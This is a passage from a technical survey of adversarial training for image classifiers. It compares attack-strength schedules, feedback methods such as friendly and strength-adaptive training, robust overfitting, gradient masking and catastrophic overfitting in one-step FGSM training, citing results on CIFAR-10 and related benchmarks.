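For their main comparison, Wang and colleagues used WideResNet, a much larger network than their eight-layer one. The C&W attack, named after Carlini and Wagner, replaces cross-entropy with a loss based on the gap between the correct class's score and the highest wrong one. The table gives accuracy on CIFAR-10, in percent:

| Training | Unaltered | FGSM | PGD-20 | C&W |
|---|---|---|---|---|
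| Standard PGD | 87.3 | 56.1 | 45.8 | 46.8 |
| Step-count schedule | 77.43 | 57.17 | 46.06 | 42.28 |
| FOSC schedule | 85.03 | 63.53 | 48.70 | 47.27 |

The step-count schedule gained almost nothing under PGD-20 and lost 4.5 points under C&W, similar to the loss Cai and colleagues measured for their plain curriculum. The FOSC schedule did better than standard training under all three attacks, but its advantage shrank from 7.4 points under FGSM to 2.9 under PGD-20 and 0.5 under C&W. Given this drop, the advantage may disappear under AutoAttack, which didn't exist at the time.

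The figures for standard training are also the ones Mądry and colleagues published, and small differences in training settings can matter more than the schedule. Pang, Yang and colleagues (2020), in *Bag of Tricks for Adversarial Training*, found that slightly changing the weight decay, a setting that keeps weights small, can lower robust accuracy by more than 7%. Wang and colleagues' results on the eight-layer network are less open to this objection because they trained all three versions with the same optimizer settings. On that network, the FOSC schedule scored 2.4 points higher than standard training under PGD-20 (42.40% against 40.02%) and 0.9 points higher under C&W (37.26% against 36.33%). Its advantage decreased for budgets as small as 2/255, where the inner maximization is easier.

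Zhang and colleagues object that neither schedule has a principled rule for when to make the examples harder, so someone must tune it for each task. They instead stop each attack soon after the model misclassifies the image. As the model becomes more robust, fooling it takes more steps, so the examples get harder without a preset schedule.

### Widening the perturbation budget

Liu and colleagues kept the number of steps fixed and scheduled the budget. Their linear warm-up is

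ε(d) = ε_min + (ε_max − ε_min) · d/D

where d is the current epoch and D is the length of the schedule. They cut off any value above the target budget. On CIFAR-10 they set ε_min to 0, ε_max to 16/255 and the target to 8/255, so the budget reaches its target halfway through and then stays there. A cosine version replaces d/D with (1 − cos(πd/D))/2, which rises more slowly at first. A quarter of the way through, the linear budget is 4/255 and the cosine budget about 2.3/255.

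They tested the models with AutoPGD, the self-tuning form of PGD in AutoAttack, using 100 steps and two different losses, and with Square Attack, which uses no gradients. Converted from error rates to accuracy, in percent, the CIFAR-10 results for single models were:

| Network and budget | Unaltered | AutoPGD, cross-entropy | AutoPGD, scale-free loss | Square Attack |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| ResNet-18, constant | 81.38 | 42.74 | 43.40 | 49.41 |
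| ResNet-18, linear | 81.45 | 44.31 | 44.55 | 50.34 |
| ResNet-18, cosine | 81.57 | 43.84 | 44.23 | 50.40 |
| VGG, constant | 71.75 | 41.82 | 41.35 | 45.63 |
| VGG, linear | 76.44 | 42.26 | 41.61 | 46.34 |
| VGG, cosine | 74.94 | 42.17 | 41.12 | 46.05 |

On ResNet-18, a standard image network, linear warm-up raised robust accuracy by 0.9 to 1.6 points, several times the variation between runs. On VGG, an older design, the robust gains were mostly below a point, and accuracy on unaltered images improved more. The cosine schedule did slightly worse on VGG than a constant budget under one attack. Robust accuracy changed in the same direction under Square Attack as under AutoPGD, so gradient masking is unlikely to explain the change.

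Liu and colleagues also report higher scores for a periodic version, which restarts the schedule twice and combines the three resulting models. With ResNet-18 and the linear schedule, this version reached 50.27% accuracy under AutoPGD with cross-entropy. But combining three models trained with a constant budget reached 49.71%, so most of the improvement came from combining models, which triples the computation needed to classify an image.

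Warm-up also made training more reliable. On MNIST, with a budget of 0.4 on a 0-to-1 pixel scale, it worked across a wider range of learning rates than a constant budget. The smallest networks failed to train with a constant budget but did well with either schedule.

### Which gains survive stronger tests

Pang and colleagues trained ResNet-18 on CIFAR-10 for 110 epochs, raising the perturbation budget linearly from zero to 8/255 over the first 10, 15 or 20 epochs. Accuracy under the full AutoAttack was 48.44%, 48.17% and 48.48% respectively, compared with 48.51% without this warm-up. Accuracy on unaltered images rose by at most 0.3 points. A short warm-up therefore has no measurable effect on robustness in this standard setting.

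This doesn't quite contradict Liu and colleagues, whose warm-up lasted for half of training. They also used the weights from the last of 200 epochs as their final model, while Pang and colleagues used the checkpoint with the best PGD-10 accuracy. That choice matters because of robust overfitting, in which test robustness slowly falls late in training while training robustness keeps rising. A long warm-up leaves fewer epochs at the full budget. Some of its gain may therefore come from less overfitting, which choosing the best checkpoint also reduces, but neither team tested this.

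Pang and colleagues also tried Zhang and colleagues' early stopping, allowing more attack steps after the first misclassification as training went on. Accuracy on unaltered images rose by three to four points, and accuracy under PGD-10 fell by less than one point. But accuracy under AutoAttack fell by about two to two and a half points, to between 45.96% and 46.6%, and most of this loss would not have shown up in a test with PGD alone.

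Other methods combine a rising budget with other changes. *Scaling Adversarial Training to Large Perturbation Bounds* (2022) raises the budget from 12/255 to 16/255 in the last quarter of training while increasing the weight of the adversarial loss. *Efficient and Effective Augmentation Strategy for Adversarial Training* (2022) combines a rising budget with a falling learning rate and a technique that smooths the loss surface, and evaluates the result with AutoAttack. Scores for such combinations don't isolate the schedule's contribution.

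The largest gains come when adapting models that others have already trained without attacks. Ngnawé, Heuillet and colleagues (2025), in *Robust Fine-Tuning from Non-Robust Pretrained Models*, adapted six such models to five tasks, including identifying aircraft types and dog breeds. Training at the full attack budget from the start often kept the models from learning the task. With a budget of 4/255, learning did not begin until around epoch 10 of 50 on a set of everyday objects, around epoch 25 on cars and after epoch 30 on aircraft.

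The schedule uses no attack for 12 epochs, raises the perturbation budget linearly until epoch 37, and then holds it. For Swin, a transformer network, on the aircraft task at 4/255, it raised accuracy on unaltered images from 7.7% to 73.8% and robust accuracy from 4.8% to 32.0%. Robust accuracy was higher with the schedule in 28 of the 30 combinations of model and task at 8/255, but the fixed budget did better in 9 of the 30 at 4/255. The gradual increase matters because jumping straight from no attack to the full budget made accuracy collapse to its starting value, usually permanently.

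Ngnawé and colleagues measured these robust accuracies with ten steps of AutoPGD and used AutoAttack only for a few checks on Swin. AutoPGD is the weaker test, so small differences between their models may not persist under AutoAttack, but a gain of 27 points is unlikely to be an artefact. The gain disappeared when they started from already robust models. With a robust Swin as the starting point, the schedule lowered robust accuracy on the aircraft task at 4/255 from 56.5% to 49.9%, but raised accuracy on unaltered images.

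Budget schedules seem to help most where training at full strength would fail or nearly fail. Liu and colleagues' results on very small networks fit this pattern, as does earlier work that Ngnawé and colleagues review. In that earlier work, a rising budget helped only at a very large target of 24/255, and warm-up improved vision transformers but did little for ResNets.

### Savings in computation

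A schedule can reduce computation only if its weak attacks require less computation than its strong ones. Cai and colleagues' early lessons do, because they use fewer steps. If the eight CIFAR-10 lessons were equally long, the average would be 3.5 steps per batch instead of 7, or 4.5 pairs of forward and backward passes instead of 8. Cai and colleagues report a significant reduction in training time for the plain curriculum, the version that lowered robustness. The survey *Recent Advances in Adversarial Training for Adversarial Robustness* (2021) also reports that curriculum methods shorten training because the number of steps varies.

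Wang and colleagues measured robustness but not time. Their rule stops the attack early on some images, but the loop runs until every image in the batch has finished, and as written it computes gradients for the whole batch at every step. One difficult image can therefore eliminate all the potential savings unless the program removes finished images from the batch.

Liu and colleagues' version of budget warm-up saves no computation because it takes ten steps however small the budget is. One could instead reduce the number of steps in proportion to the budget. With their linear schedule, PGD-10 would then average 5.5 steps in the first half of training and 10 in the second, for about 20% fewer passes overall. *Adversarial Training with Complementary Labels* (2022) tests this kind of rule on handwritten Japanese characters, in an unusual setting where each training label names a class the image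 does not belong to. The rule performed about as well as a schedule with a fixed number of steps, but some runs became unstable.

*Fine-Grained Iterative Adversarial Attacks with Limited Computation Budget* (2025) schedules the precision of the attack's calculations instead. On CIFAR-10, this substantially reduced computation but did not improve robustness, and accuracy was comparable to standard PGD training. Changing the precision gradually, on an exponential schedule, gave more consistent results than a constant threshold, which was very sensitive to the value chosen.

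## Keeping examples equally hard as the model improves

A schedule fixed before training strengthens the attack whether or not the model has improved. A feedback method instead sets a target for some measure of difficulty, checks that measure during training, and adjusts the attack when it drifts from the target.

Zhang and colleagues counted the PGD steps needed to make the model misclassify each training image, and found that the average rose as training went on, with small jumps at epochs 60 and 90, when they cut the learning rate. An attack with a fixed number of steps would therefore fool the model less and less often.

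The table below uses invented numbers to show the problem and a simple remedy. One run uses PGD-10 with a fixed budget of 8/255. A second run adjusts its budget every 20 epochs to bring the attack success rate to 60%, multiplying the budget by this target rate and dividing by the measured rate. The example assumes that the success rate is proportional to the budget and that both models are equally robust at each epoch.

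| Epoch | Success rate, fixed 8/255 | Success rate with feedback, before adjustment | New budget | Success rate after adjustment |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| 20 | 80% | 80% | 6/255 | 60% |
| 40 | 64% | 48% | 7.5/255 | 60% |
| 60 | 60% | 56% | 8/255 | 60% |
| 80 | 48% | 48% | 10/255 | 60% |
| 100 | 40% | 50% | 12/255 | 60% |

*Illustrative numbers, not experimental results.*

The rule keeps the examples equally hard, but it doesn't necessarily keep their quality steady. The success rate falls when the search gets worse, but also when the model improves and the search stays just as good. If only the model has changed, the trainer can restore the rate only by widening the budget, which changes the task the model has to learn. If the search has become worse, more steps or a better step size could restore quality at the same budget.

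Feedback may also need to act gradually. *Taming the Long Tail* (Zhang, Guo and colleagues, 2026) proves an upper bound on a model's final robust risk (its expected loss under attack) that grows with the distance between the adversarial examples of successive training iterations. The paper's method, designed for datasets in which some classes are rare, adjusts the budget by class and iteration. It also rebalances the classes, so its results can't isolate the effect of keeping difficulty steady.

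### Holding the loss at a target

*Strength-Adaptive Adversarial Training* (Yu, Zhou and colleagues, 2022) sets a target for the loss instead of the success rate. It looks for the example with the lowest loss that is still at least ρ, whereas ordinary adversarial training looks for the highest loss within a fixed budget. With ρ = 1.5, the model gives the correct class a probability of at most e^−1.5, or about 22%, on these examples.

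The search for each image starts with a budget of zero. If the loss is already at least ρ, the image goes into training unchanged. Otherwise the budget grows by 2/255, the attack takes up to three PGD steps, and the search stops as soon as the loss reaches ρ. If three steps aren't enough, the budget grows again, up to a maximum ε_max. The maximum is necessary because the loss on some images never reaches ρ, even when the attack can set every pixel to any value.

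The budget therefore differs between images and tends to rise as the model improves. Training failed when the target loss ρ exceeded 2.2. A model that gives ten classes equal probability has a loss of ln 10, or about 2.30, so a target above 2.2 requires examples on which the model does barely better than guessing.

With ρ = 1.5 and a very large ε_max, the gap between training and test robustness was small, and test robustness didn't fall late in training. For their AutoAttack tests, however, Yu and colleagues split the method in two. One version only weakens examples whose loss would exceed the target, and keeps the budget at 8/255. The other only strengthens examples whose loss would fall short, and lets the budget grow. The table gives accuracy on CIFAR-10, in percent, at the best checkpoint and at the end of training:

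| Training | Unaltered, best | PGD-20, best | AutoAttack, best | AutoAttack, last |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Standard, 8/255 | 82.02 | 52.59 | 48.23 | 42.88 |
| Weakening only, 8/255, ρ = 1.5 | 82.97 | 52.87 | 45.54 | 42.77 |
| Strengthening only, up to 14/255, ρ = 1.7 | 76.37 | 56.31 | 48.86 | 47.17 |

Weakening the examples lowered accuracy under AutoAttack by 2.7 points but raised it slightly under PGD-20. Strengthening them raised accuracy by 3.7 points under PGD-20 but only 0.6 under AutoAttack, and lowered it by 5.7 points on unaltered images. The 0.6-point gain came from the best of 19 combinations of ρ and ε_max. Eight of these combinations beat standard training at the best checkpoint, and all 19 did at the last checkpoint.

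The strengthened version has a steadier loss than standard training, but it also uses a larger budget. With ε_max at 14/255, a difficult image can take 21 attack steps, about twice as many as in PGD-10. Yu and colleagues acknowledge that starting each search from a budget of zero slows training. Their AutoAttack results don't include a standard model trained at a fixed 14/255, so they don't separate the effect of feedback from that of the larger budget.

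They also combined the method with adversarial weight perturbation, which shifts the model's weights in a harmful direction during training and already prevents most robust overfitting. With this addition, the best strengthened version raised AutoAttack accuracy from 49.96% to 50.67% at the best checkpoint, but only from 49.28% to 49.29% at the last. This suggests that most of the earlier gain at the last checkpoint came from reducing robust overfitting.

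### Do weakening examples cause robust overfitting?

Rice, Wong and Kolter (2020) gave the first detailed account of robust overfitting in *Overfitting in adversarially robust deep learning*. They trained a network on CIFAR-10 with PGD and cut the learning rate at epochs 100 and 150. Test accuracy under PGD-10 reached 56.8% shortly after the first cut, then fell to 48.6% by the end of training, while the robust training loss kept falling. On the much larger ImageNet dataset, robust accuracy at a budget of 4/255 fell from 37.3% to 14.5%.

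Smoother learning-rate schedules and different network sizes didn't prevent the decline. Penalties on the weights and several kinds of data augmentation did no better than keeping the best checkpoint. Adding unlabelled images was the one partial exception. It sometimes produced a better model, but its results were erratic. Keeping the best checkpoint also let ordinary PGD training match TRADES, which had a published robust accuracy of 56.6%. A method that prevents robust overfitting therefore has to beat the best checkpoint of standard training. By that standard, strength-adaptive training gains 0.6 points, although it leads by 4.3 points at the last checkpoint.

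Yu and colleagues attribute the problem to attacks with a fixed budget, which become relatively weak as the network becomes more robust. They argue that the network then uses its limited capacity to resist weak attacks and loses its defence against strong ones. Their comparison of checkpoints fits this explanation, since the last checkpoint was slightly better than the best one under small test budgets but much worse under large ones.

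Yu, Han and colleagues, including several of the same researchers, tested this more directly in *Understanding Robust Overfitting of Adversarial Training and Beyond* (2022). They kept the budget at 8/255 and removed examples from training according to their loss. Removing low-loss examples eliminated robust overfitting, while removing high-loss ones did not. Most of the harm came from examples whose loss became low only after the first learning-rate cut. *Boundary Adversarial Examples Against Adversarial Overfitting* (2022) reports that late in standard training, more than 40% of training examples had a loss below 0.5, meaning that the model gave the correct class a probability above 61% despite the attack. The share was 20% with a remedy from Yu, Han and colleagues that perturbs the weights to raise low losses.

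This experiment separates difficulty from budget size, but it doesn't show that a stronger attack would help. A training example can have a low loss because the attack is poor or because the model has memorized the image. Removing low-loss examples stops the model from fitting them further, much as early stopping does for the whole training set. Removing them could therefore prevent overfitting even if every attack had found the worst input.

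The effect of budget size also counts against the simple theory that easy examples are harmful in themselves. If they were, overfitting should be worst at small budgets, where most examples have a low loss. Yu, Han and colleagues trained with budgets from 0 to 10/255 and found no robust overfitting at small budgets. *Identifying and Understanding Cross-Class Features in Adversarial Training* (2025) likewise reports that overfitting was slight at 2/255 and more severe at larger budgets. Yu, Han and colleagues attribute overfitting to a mismatch, in which some examples are too easy for the strength of the attack. This explanation fits the data better, but it gives no obvious target for a feedback rule.

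The pattern offers some support for strength-adaptive training. Larger fixed budgets made overfitting worse, at least up to 10/255, so a larger budget alone probably doesn't explain why the strengthened version overfitted less. The comparison is loose because Yu, Han and colleagues tested each model at its own training budget.

Other explanations don't depend on the attack becoming weaker:

- Dong and colleagues, whose work Yu, Han and colleagues discuss, attribute robust overfitting to the memorization of high-loss examples.
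- *Toward Understanding Adversarial Distillation* (2026) follows test images that lose their robustness between the best and last checkpoints. The model still classifies the unaltered versions correctly, but a smaller change now fools it, probably because it has memorized noise in the training images.
- *Identifying and Understanding Cross-Class Features in Adversarial Training* looks for the cause in the features that a network shares between classes.
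- The theoretical work that *PRBench* (2025) summarizes points to the roughness of the adversarial loss as the weights change, which adds a term to the expected gap between training and test performance.

According to the memorization accounts, overfitting makes examples easier, rather than easier examples causing overfitting. The removal experiment is hard to reconcile with Dong and colleagues' version, but is compatible with the memorization of noise.

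*Algorithms for Adversarially Robust Deep Learning* uses an attack that maximizes the margin by which a wrong class beats the correct one, instead of maximizing cross-entropy. Training on these examples eliminated robust overfitting in the paper's experiments. The choice of examples may therefore affect overfitting even when nobody adjusts their difficulty over time.

### Stopping soon after misclassification

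A feedback rule can also adjust the attack for each image separately. Friendly adversarial training, the early-stopping method of Zhang and colleagues, runs PGD until the model misclassifies the image, then takes τ more steps and stops. They recommend a τ between 0 and 3. If the attack never succeeds, it uses all K steps. The misclassified examples therefore lie a similar distance past the decision boundary throughout training.

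The rule deliberately produces examples weaker than the worst case. In the original tests on WideResNet, training with a budget of 8/255 gave 89.34% accuracy on unaltered images and 46.13% under PGD-20, which is 2.0 and 0.3 points above the published figures for standard training. Raising the training budget to 16/255 changed these accuracies to 87.00% and 49.86%, so most of the gain in robustness came from the larger budget. Stopping early helped make that budget usable, since standard training of a ResNet-18 largely failed beyond about 15/255.

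Friendly training is less robust to AutoAttack than standard training at the usual budget. *Probabilistic Margins for Instance Reweighting in Adversarial Training* (2021) compares the methods over five runs each. Friendly training had an AutoAttack accuracy of 43.90% on ResNet-18, against 44.90% for standard training, and 47.48% on WideResNet, against 48.46%. Its accuracy on unaltered images was 3.1 points higher on ResNet-18 and 1.9 points higher on WideResNet. Pang and colleagues found the same trade-off, with a larger loss of robustness.

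Gradient masking doesn't seem to be the reason. On ResNet-18, switching the attack from PGD-100 to AutoAttack lowered accuracy by 2.9 points for friendly training and 4.0 points for standard training, so PGD didn't overestimate the friendly model's robustness any more than the standard model's. Training on weaker examples traded some robustness for accuracy on unaltered images. The weakening-only version of strength-adaptive training, which also stops early on images that are easy to attack, had a similar result.

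### Interpolating to a chosen margin

Ye, Kannan and Prasanna (2024), in *Adversarial Training in Low-Label Regimes with Margin-Based Interpolation*, control more precisely how far an example crosses the boundary. Their method is for datasets with few labels. For CIFAR-10, they kept the labels for only 4,000 images and used a separately trained model to supply approximate labels for the rest.

The method first runs standard PGD-10. It then searches the straight line between the original image and the PGD example for the point where the highest class score exceeds the correct class's score by a small margin ρ. For example, if "dog" scores 0.48 and the correct class, "horse", scores 0.43, the margin is 0.05. Ye and colleagues set ρ to 0.05 and doubled it at epoch 75.

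Three rounds of binary search find this point approximately. Suppose the PGD example changes a pixel by 8 and the target margin lies 60% of the way along the line. The search first tries the midpoint, where the margin is too small, then 75%, where it is too large, and then 62.5%, where it is slightly too large. It keeps 62.5%, which changes the pixel by 5. Each round needs only a forward pass, and total training time on CIFAR-10 rose by about 6%, from 4.82 to 5.10 hours.

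The full method is not a pure test of steady difficulty, for two reasons. First, the loss combines the interpolated example with the original PGD example, and on CIFAR-10 the PGD example had the larger weight (0.6 against 0.4). Second, the budget follows a schedule fixed in advance, rising to 10/255 by epoch 70 and then returning to 8/255. Ye and colleagues tested the two parts separately. The table gives AutoAttack accuracy on CIFAR-10, in percent, for two ways of training with few labels. RST is the simpler one, and SRST-AWR gives images different weights. The schedule in the SRST-AWR column peaks at epoch 60.

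| Addition | RST | SRST-AWR |
|---|---|---|
| None | 50.68 | 51.67 |
| Interpolation only | 50.90 | 51.68 |
| Budget schedule only | 50.85 | 51.77 |
| Both | 51.21 | 52.00 |

Interpolation alone gained 0.22 points in one case and 0.01 in the other, which isn't a measurable improvement given that results varied by 0.13 to 0.22 points across three runs. The combination did slightly better, but it also exposed the model to larger perturbations. When Ye and colleagues trained only on interpolated examples, allowing a larger margin improved robustness to AutoAttack and lowered accuracy on unaltered images, which again suggests that weaker examples increase accuracy but reduce robustness.

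Ye and colleagues also tested Customized Adversarial Training, an earlier method whose examples barely cross the boundary. On fully labelled CIFAR-10, its accuracy was 66.11% under PGD-20 but only 16.76% under AutoAttack. They suggest that its examples were too weak to prepare the model for strong attacks. The 49-point gap also means that PGD missed adversarial examples that AutoAttack found for about half of all images, which is the usual sign of gradient masking. On the same dataset, adding friendly training to TRADES raised AutoAttack accuracy only from 50.63% to 50.70%, and adding their own method brought it to 50.99%.

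### Giving hard examples more weight

*Geometry-aware Instance-reweighted Adversarial Training* (2020) keeps the attack the same but reweights the training examples. It estimates an image's distance from the decision boundary by the number of PGD steps needed to fool the model. Images that need fewer steps get more weight, and the average weight stays at 1. All images count equally in the first part of training, when the boundary is still unreliable. As the model improves, the method keeps giving more weight to images on which attacks still succeed, but it doesn't make any example harder.

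A WideResNet trained with geometry-aware reweighting reached 53.76% accuracy under PGD-20, against 46.73% for standard training. In *Evaluating the Robustness of Geometry-Aware Instance-Reweighted Adversarial Training*, Hitaj, Masi and colleagues (2021) multiplied the network's outputs by 10 before computing the attack's loss, and its accuracy under PGD-20 fell to 43.89%. The same change weakened the attack against models trained with the standard and friendly methods. Ordinary PGD with 200 small steps had barely reduced the reweighted model's accuracy, so a longer search alone wouldn't have exposed the problem.

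Hitaj and colleagues diagnose subtle gradient masking, which could arise from the way cross-entropy is calculated. When a network's outputs are close together, the gradient pushes towards all the wrong classes at once. Scaling the outputs up concentrates the push on the strongest wrong class, which the attack can reach most easily. An attack can also fail when the outputs are too large, as in the earlier case from Croce and Hein, where dividing them helped.

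The AutoAttack results in *Probabilistic Margins for Instance Reweighting in Adversarial Training* are worse still:

| Training, ResNet-18 on CIFAR-10 | PGD-100 | AutoAttack |
|---|---|---|
| Standard | 48.91 | 44.90 |
| Geometry-aware weights | 54.81 | 33.35 |
| Margin-based weights | 55.25 | 44.22 |
| TRADES | 52.66 | 48.10 |
| TRADES with margin-based weights | 53.68 | 50.60 |

Masking explains why PGD overestimated the geometry-aware model's robustness, but the model was also less robust than one trained with equal weights. One likely reason is that the number of steps PGD needs to fool the model is a poor measure of how vulnerable an image is. In one example, PGD stopped making progress after 14 steps and still hadn't fooled the model after 50, but a version with momentum and a better step size succeeded at step 15. The geometry-aware method would have treated that image as safe and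 given it little weight.

*Probabilistic Margins for Instance Reweighting in Adversarial Training* proposes weights based on the gap between the probabilities of the correct class and the most likely wrong class. Adding these weights to standard training again produced a large gain under PGD and none under AutoAttack. Adding them to TRADES produced a gain under AutoAttack of 2.5 points on ResNet-18 but only 0.5 on WideResNet. Reweighting can therefore produce a real gain, but these results provide little evidence about keeping example quality steady, because the attack stays the same.

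### Preserving a share of the reward

Attack strength is harder to choose in reinforcement learning, where an agent learns by trying actions and receiving rewards. A perturbation affects the next action and everything that follows, and an attack that is too strong can leave the agent with no reward to learn from. *Reward-Preserving Attacks For Robust Reinforcement Learning* (Schott, Gherbi and colleagues, 2026) gives the example of a narrow bridge, where heavy interference that an agent may cope with in open country can make the task impossible.

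Their attack must leave a share α of the achievable reward within reach. Let Q be the expected total reward from the current state and action under the best policy without an attack, and let Q_worst be the expected reward under the worst permitted attack. The attack may be as strong as it likes, provided that an agent adapted to it can still expect at least

Q_worst + α(Q − Q_worst)

If Q is 100, Q_worst is 20 and α is 0.6, a value of at least 20 + 0.6 × 80 = 68 must remain achievable under the attack. A smaller α permits stronger attacks.

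No one can compute these values exactly for a large task, so a second network learns to predict the reward for each attack magnitude. At every step, the method checks 40 magnitudes and takes the largest that meets the target as a limit. It then draws the attack's magnitude from a distribution that puts 99% of draws below this limit. The average draw is about a fifth of the limit, so most attacks are mild and a few are severe.

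Schott and colleagues tested the method on HalfCheetah, a simulated running robot, by altering what a pretrained agent observed. After 30 million further training steps, agents trained with α between 0.3 and 0.7 did well across a range of attack magnitudes, and α = 0.6 did best. Agents trained at a constant magnitude did well mainly at that magnitude. Agents trained at uniformly random magnitudes were more broadly robust, but earned less reward than the α = 0.6 agent, with or without an attack. Under other kinds of attack, some of the simpler methods did slightly better at particular magnitudes.

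The comparison with random magnitudes shows that variety alone doesn't explain the result. But the adaptive method also drew from a differently shaped distribution and sometimes exceeded the limit used to set its targets. A fairer control would use the same mix of mild and severe attacks without matching them to the agent's situation. The evidence also comes from one environment and three training runs per setting. The attacks were single gradient steps or random noise, and none was comparable to AutoAttack.

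### Separating steady difficulty from other changes

The table below lists what each image method changed besides the difficulty of the examples. The last column gives the change in AutoAttack accuracy on CIFAR-10, in percentage points, from the same study's baseline. Where a study tested several networks, the figure is for ResNet-18.

| Method | Other changes | AutoAttack |
|---|---|---|
| Strength-adaptive, weakening only | None | −2.7 |
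| Strength-adaptive, strengthening only | Larger budget, more steps | +0.6 |
| Friendly training | Fewer steps | −1.0 |
| Interpolation only | Three extra forward passes | +0.2 and 0.0 |
| Interpolation with budget schedule | Larger budget for part of training | +0.5 and +0.3 |
| Geometry-aware weights | Different weights, same attack | −11.6 |

The weakening-only version, friendly training and interpolation alone come closest to isolating the effect of steady difficulty, since they don't enlarge the budget, add much computation or reweight the images. None of them clearly improved robustness. But they all keep difficulty steady by weakening examples that would otherwise be harder, so they don't show whether it would help to improve the search instead as the model becomes more robust, while keeping the budget at 8/255.

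A direct test would hold FOSC, or the shortfall against a much longer attack, constant throughout training and compare this with training on a fixed attack that uses the same total number of steps. The gain would probably be small on standard image benchmarks, where Gowal and colleagues and Wang and colleagues saw little benefit from more than ten attack steps. If ten steps already come close enough to the worst input, attack success falls mostly because the model has improved, and restoring the examples' quality would make little difference.

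## Why training on one-step attacks can suddenly fail

Example quality can collapse within an epoch when each attack takes one step, whereas it drifts slowly when each attack takes ten. Wong and colleagues trained a network on CIFAR-10 with plain FGSM, starting every attack from the unaltered image. The finished network classified 85.18% of unaltered test images correctly, but none under PGD with 50 steps and 10 restarts. This failure is called catastrophic overfitting. The model's robustness to PGD disappears on the training images too, so the model overfits to the training attack more than to the training images.

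Andriushchenko and Flammarion tracked one collapse on test images, with a perturbation budget of 8/255. Around epoch 23, accuracy under PGD fell from 40.1% to 0.0%, while accuracy under FGSM, the training attack, rose from 43.5% to 86.7%. FGSM had stopped finding harmful perturbations, so the model was training on examples that were no longer adversarial. Testing with FGSM alone would have made the model seem twice as robust.

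### One step on a curved loss

FGSM's single step finds the worst-case perturbation when the loss is linear within the perturbation budget, a property called local linearity. If the gradient changes along the step, FGSM can overshoot the point where the loss is highest.

In a hypothetical example, an input moves a distance t in the direction FGSM chooses, with a budget of 8. The loss is 0.9 + 0.05t for a healthy model and 0.5 + 0.96t − 0.125t² for a collapsed one.

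| Distance moved, t | Loss, healthy model | Loss, collapsed model |
|---|---|---|
| 0 (unaltered image) | 0.90 | 0.50 |
| 2 | 1.00 | 1.92 |
| 4 | 1.10 | 2.34 |
| 6 | 1.20 | 1.76 |
| 8 (FGSM) | 1.30 | 0.18 |

*Illustrative numbers, not experimental results.*

On the healthy model, FGSM finds the highest loss in the budget. On the collapsed model, the slope at the start still points towards t = 8, but the loss peaks near t = 4 and then falls. The collapsed model gives the correct class a probability of 84% at the FGSM point (t = 8), compared with 61% on the unaltered image and less than 10% halfway between the two. The training loss has therefore dropped from 1.30 to 0.18, while the worst loss in the budget has risen from 1.30 to 2.34.

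PGD with a step size of 2 does better. The slope is 0.96 at the start, 0.46 at t = 2 and −0.04 at t = 4, so the search climbs to 4 and then alternates between 2 and 4. After ten steps it is at 4, very close to the peak.

In this example, the error of FGSM's straight-line forecast at distance t is 0.125t², so doubling the budget from 4 to 8 quadruples the error from 2 to 8. This helps explain why collapse depends so strongly on the budget. In Andriushchenko and Flammarion's CIFAR-10 experiments, plain FGSM training worked up to 6/255, and adding a random start extended this to 9/255. On ImageNet, plain FGSM training did not collapse at 2/255 or 4/255.

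Collapsed networks do have loss surfaces of roughly this shape. *SORA* (Teymourian, Moslemi and colleagues, 2026) tested a network that had collapsed during training at 8/255. FGSM steps of 2/255 lowered its accuracy sharply, but its accuracy stayed high under steps of 6/255. *Investigating Catastrophic Overfitting in Fast Adversarial Training* (He, Li and colleagues, 2023) gradually lengthened the FGSM step on a single image. The probability of the correct class fell, then recovered as the step approached the size used in training. Kim and colleagues describe the same change as a distortion of the decision boundary, as summarized in *Understanding Catastrophic Overfitting in Adversarial Training* (2021).

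### Too little variety, or too much curvature?

Wong and colleagues suspected that FGSM examples were too uniform. Starting from the unaltered image, FGSM changes each pixel by exactly +ε or −ε, so every example lies at a corner of the permitted region. A model could learn to resist attacks only at those corners. Two results seemed to support this. Starting from a random point inside the region raised final accuracy under PGD from 0.00% to 44.01%. Doubling the step size to 16/255, which pushes the pixels back to the edge, returned accuracy to 0.00%.

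Andriushchenko and Flammarion tested the idea by running PGD-10 and then moving each perturbation to a corner. Training on these examples gave a robust accuracy of 50.64%, compared with 50.48% for ordinary PGD-10. A model can therefore become robust by training only on corner perturbations, if the search finds harmful ones.

They attribute the collapse to a loss of local linearity instead. Their measure of local linearity, gradient alignment, fell from 0.95 to 0.05 within an epoch as the model collapsed. In their view, a random start helps mainly by making the average perturbation shorter, equivalent to changing each pixel by about 7/255 instead of 8/255. Plain FGSM with a step of 7/255 did almost as well as FGSM with a random start (45.35% against 45.60%, both with early stopping).

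However, shorter perturbations can't be the whole reason. Ortiz-Jimenez, de Jorge and colleagues (2022), in *Catastrophic overfitting can be induced with discriminative non-robust features*, note that later work prevented collapse while using larger perturbations. The evidence for local linearity is stronger. Andriushchenko and Flammarion reproduced the collapse in a network with a single convolutional layer of four filters. One filter had become an edge detector that greatly amplified small pixel noise. Setting it to zero raised gradient alignment from 0.08 to 0.71, about its value before the collapse. They could not find such a filter in deep networks.

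They also proved that a wide one-layer network with random initial weights has a gradient alignment of at least 0.5. A ResNet-18 started at 0.85. This high initial alignment explains why FGSM works early in training, but not why training later makes the loss more curved.

### What makes the loss bend

Ortiz-Jimenez and colleagues looked for the cause by making networks collapse on purpose. They added a faint pattern, different for each class, to every CIFAR-10 image and varied its strength. At budgets of 4/255 and 6/255, FGSM training on the original images did not collapse. It also worked when the pattern was much weaker or much stronger than the budget. When the pattern's strength was about equal to the budget, robust accuracy fell to zero.

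They explain this as a shortcut. A pattern about as strong as the attack is easy to learn but not enough for robustness, so the network has to combine it with features of the photograph itself. Combining them makes the network more nonlinear, until FGSM stops working. The network then no longer needs the harder features, and it relies on the easy ones.

Several measurements fit this sequence. Curvature rose steeply at first under both FGSM and PGD training. It then levelled off under PGD but rose sharply again under FGSM, ending about 100 times higher. After the collapse, the network also performed poorly on the original photographs without the added patterns. When the parts of each photograph that overlapped with the patterns were removed, curvature stayed low and no setting tested produced a collapse.

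The evidence is less complete for ordinary images. Removing fine detail from CIFAR-10 raised the final robust accuracy of FGSM training at 8/255 from 0.0% to 47.0%, so the content of the images matters. At 16/255, the same filter left robust accuracy at 0.0%. *Identifying and Understanding Cross-Class Features in Adversarial Training* reports that a collapsed network loses almost all the features it had shared between classes. This is compatible with a shortcut, but the loss could be a result of the collapse rather than its cause.

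### Perturbations that carry the label

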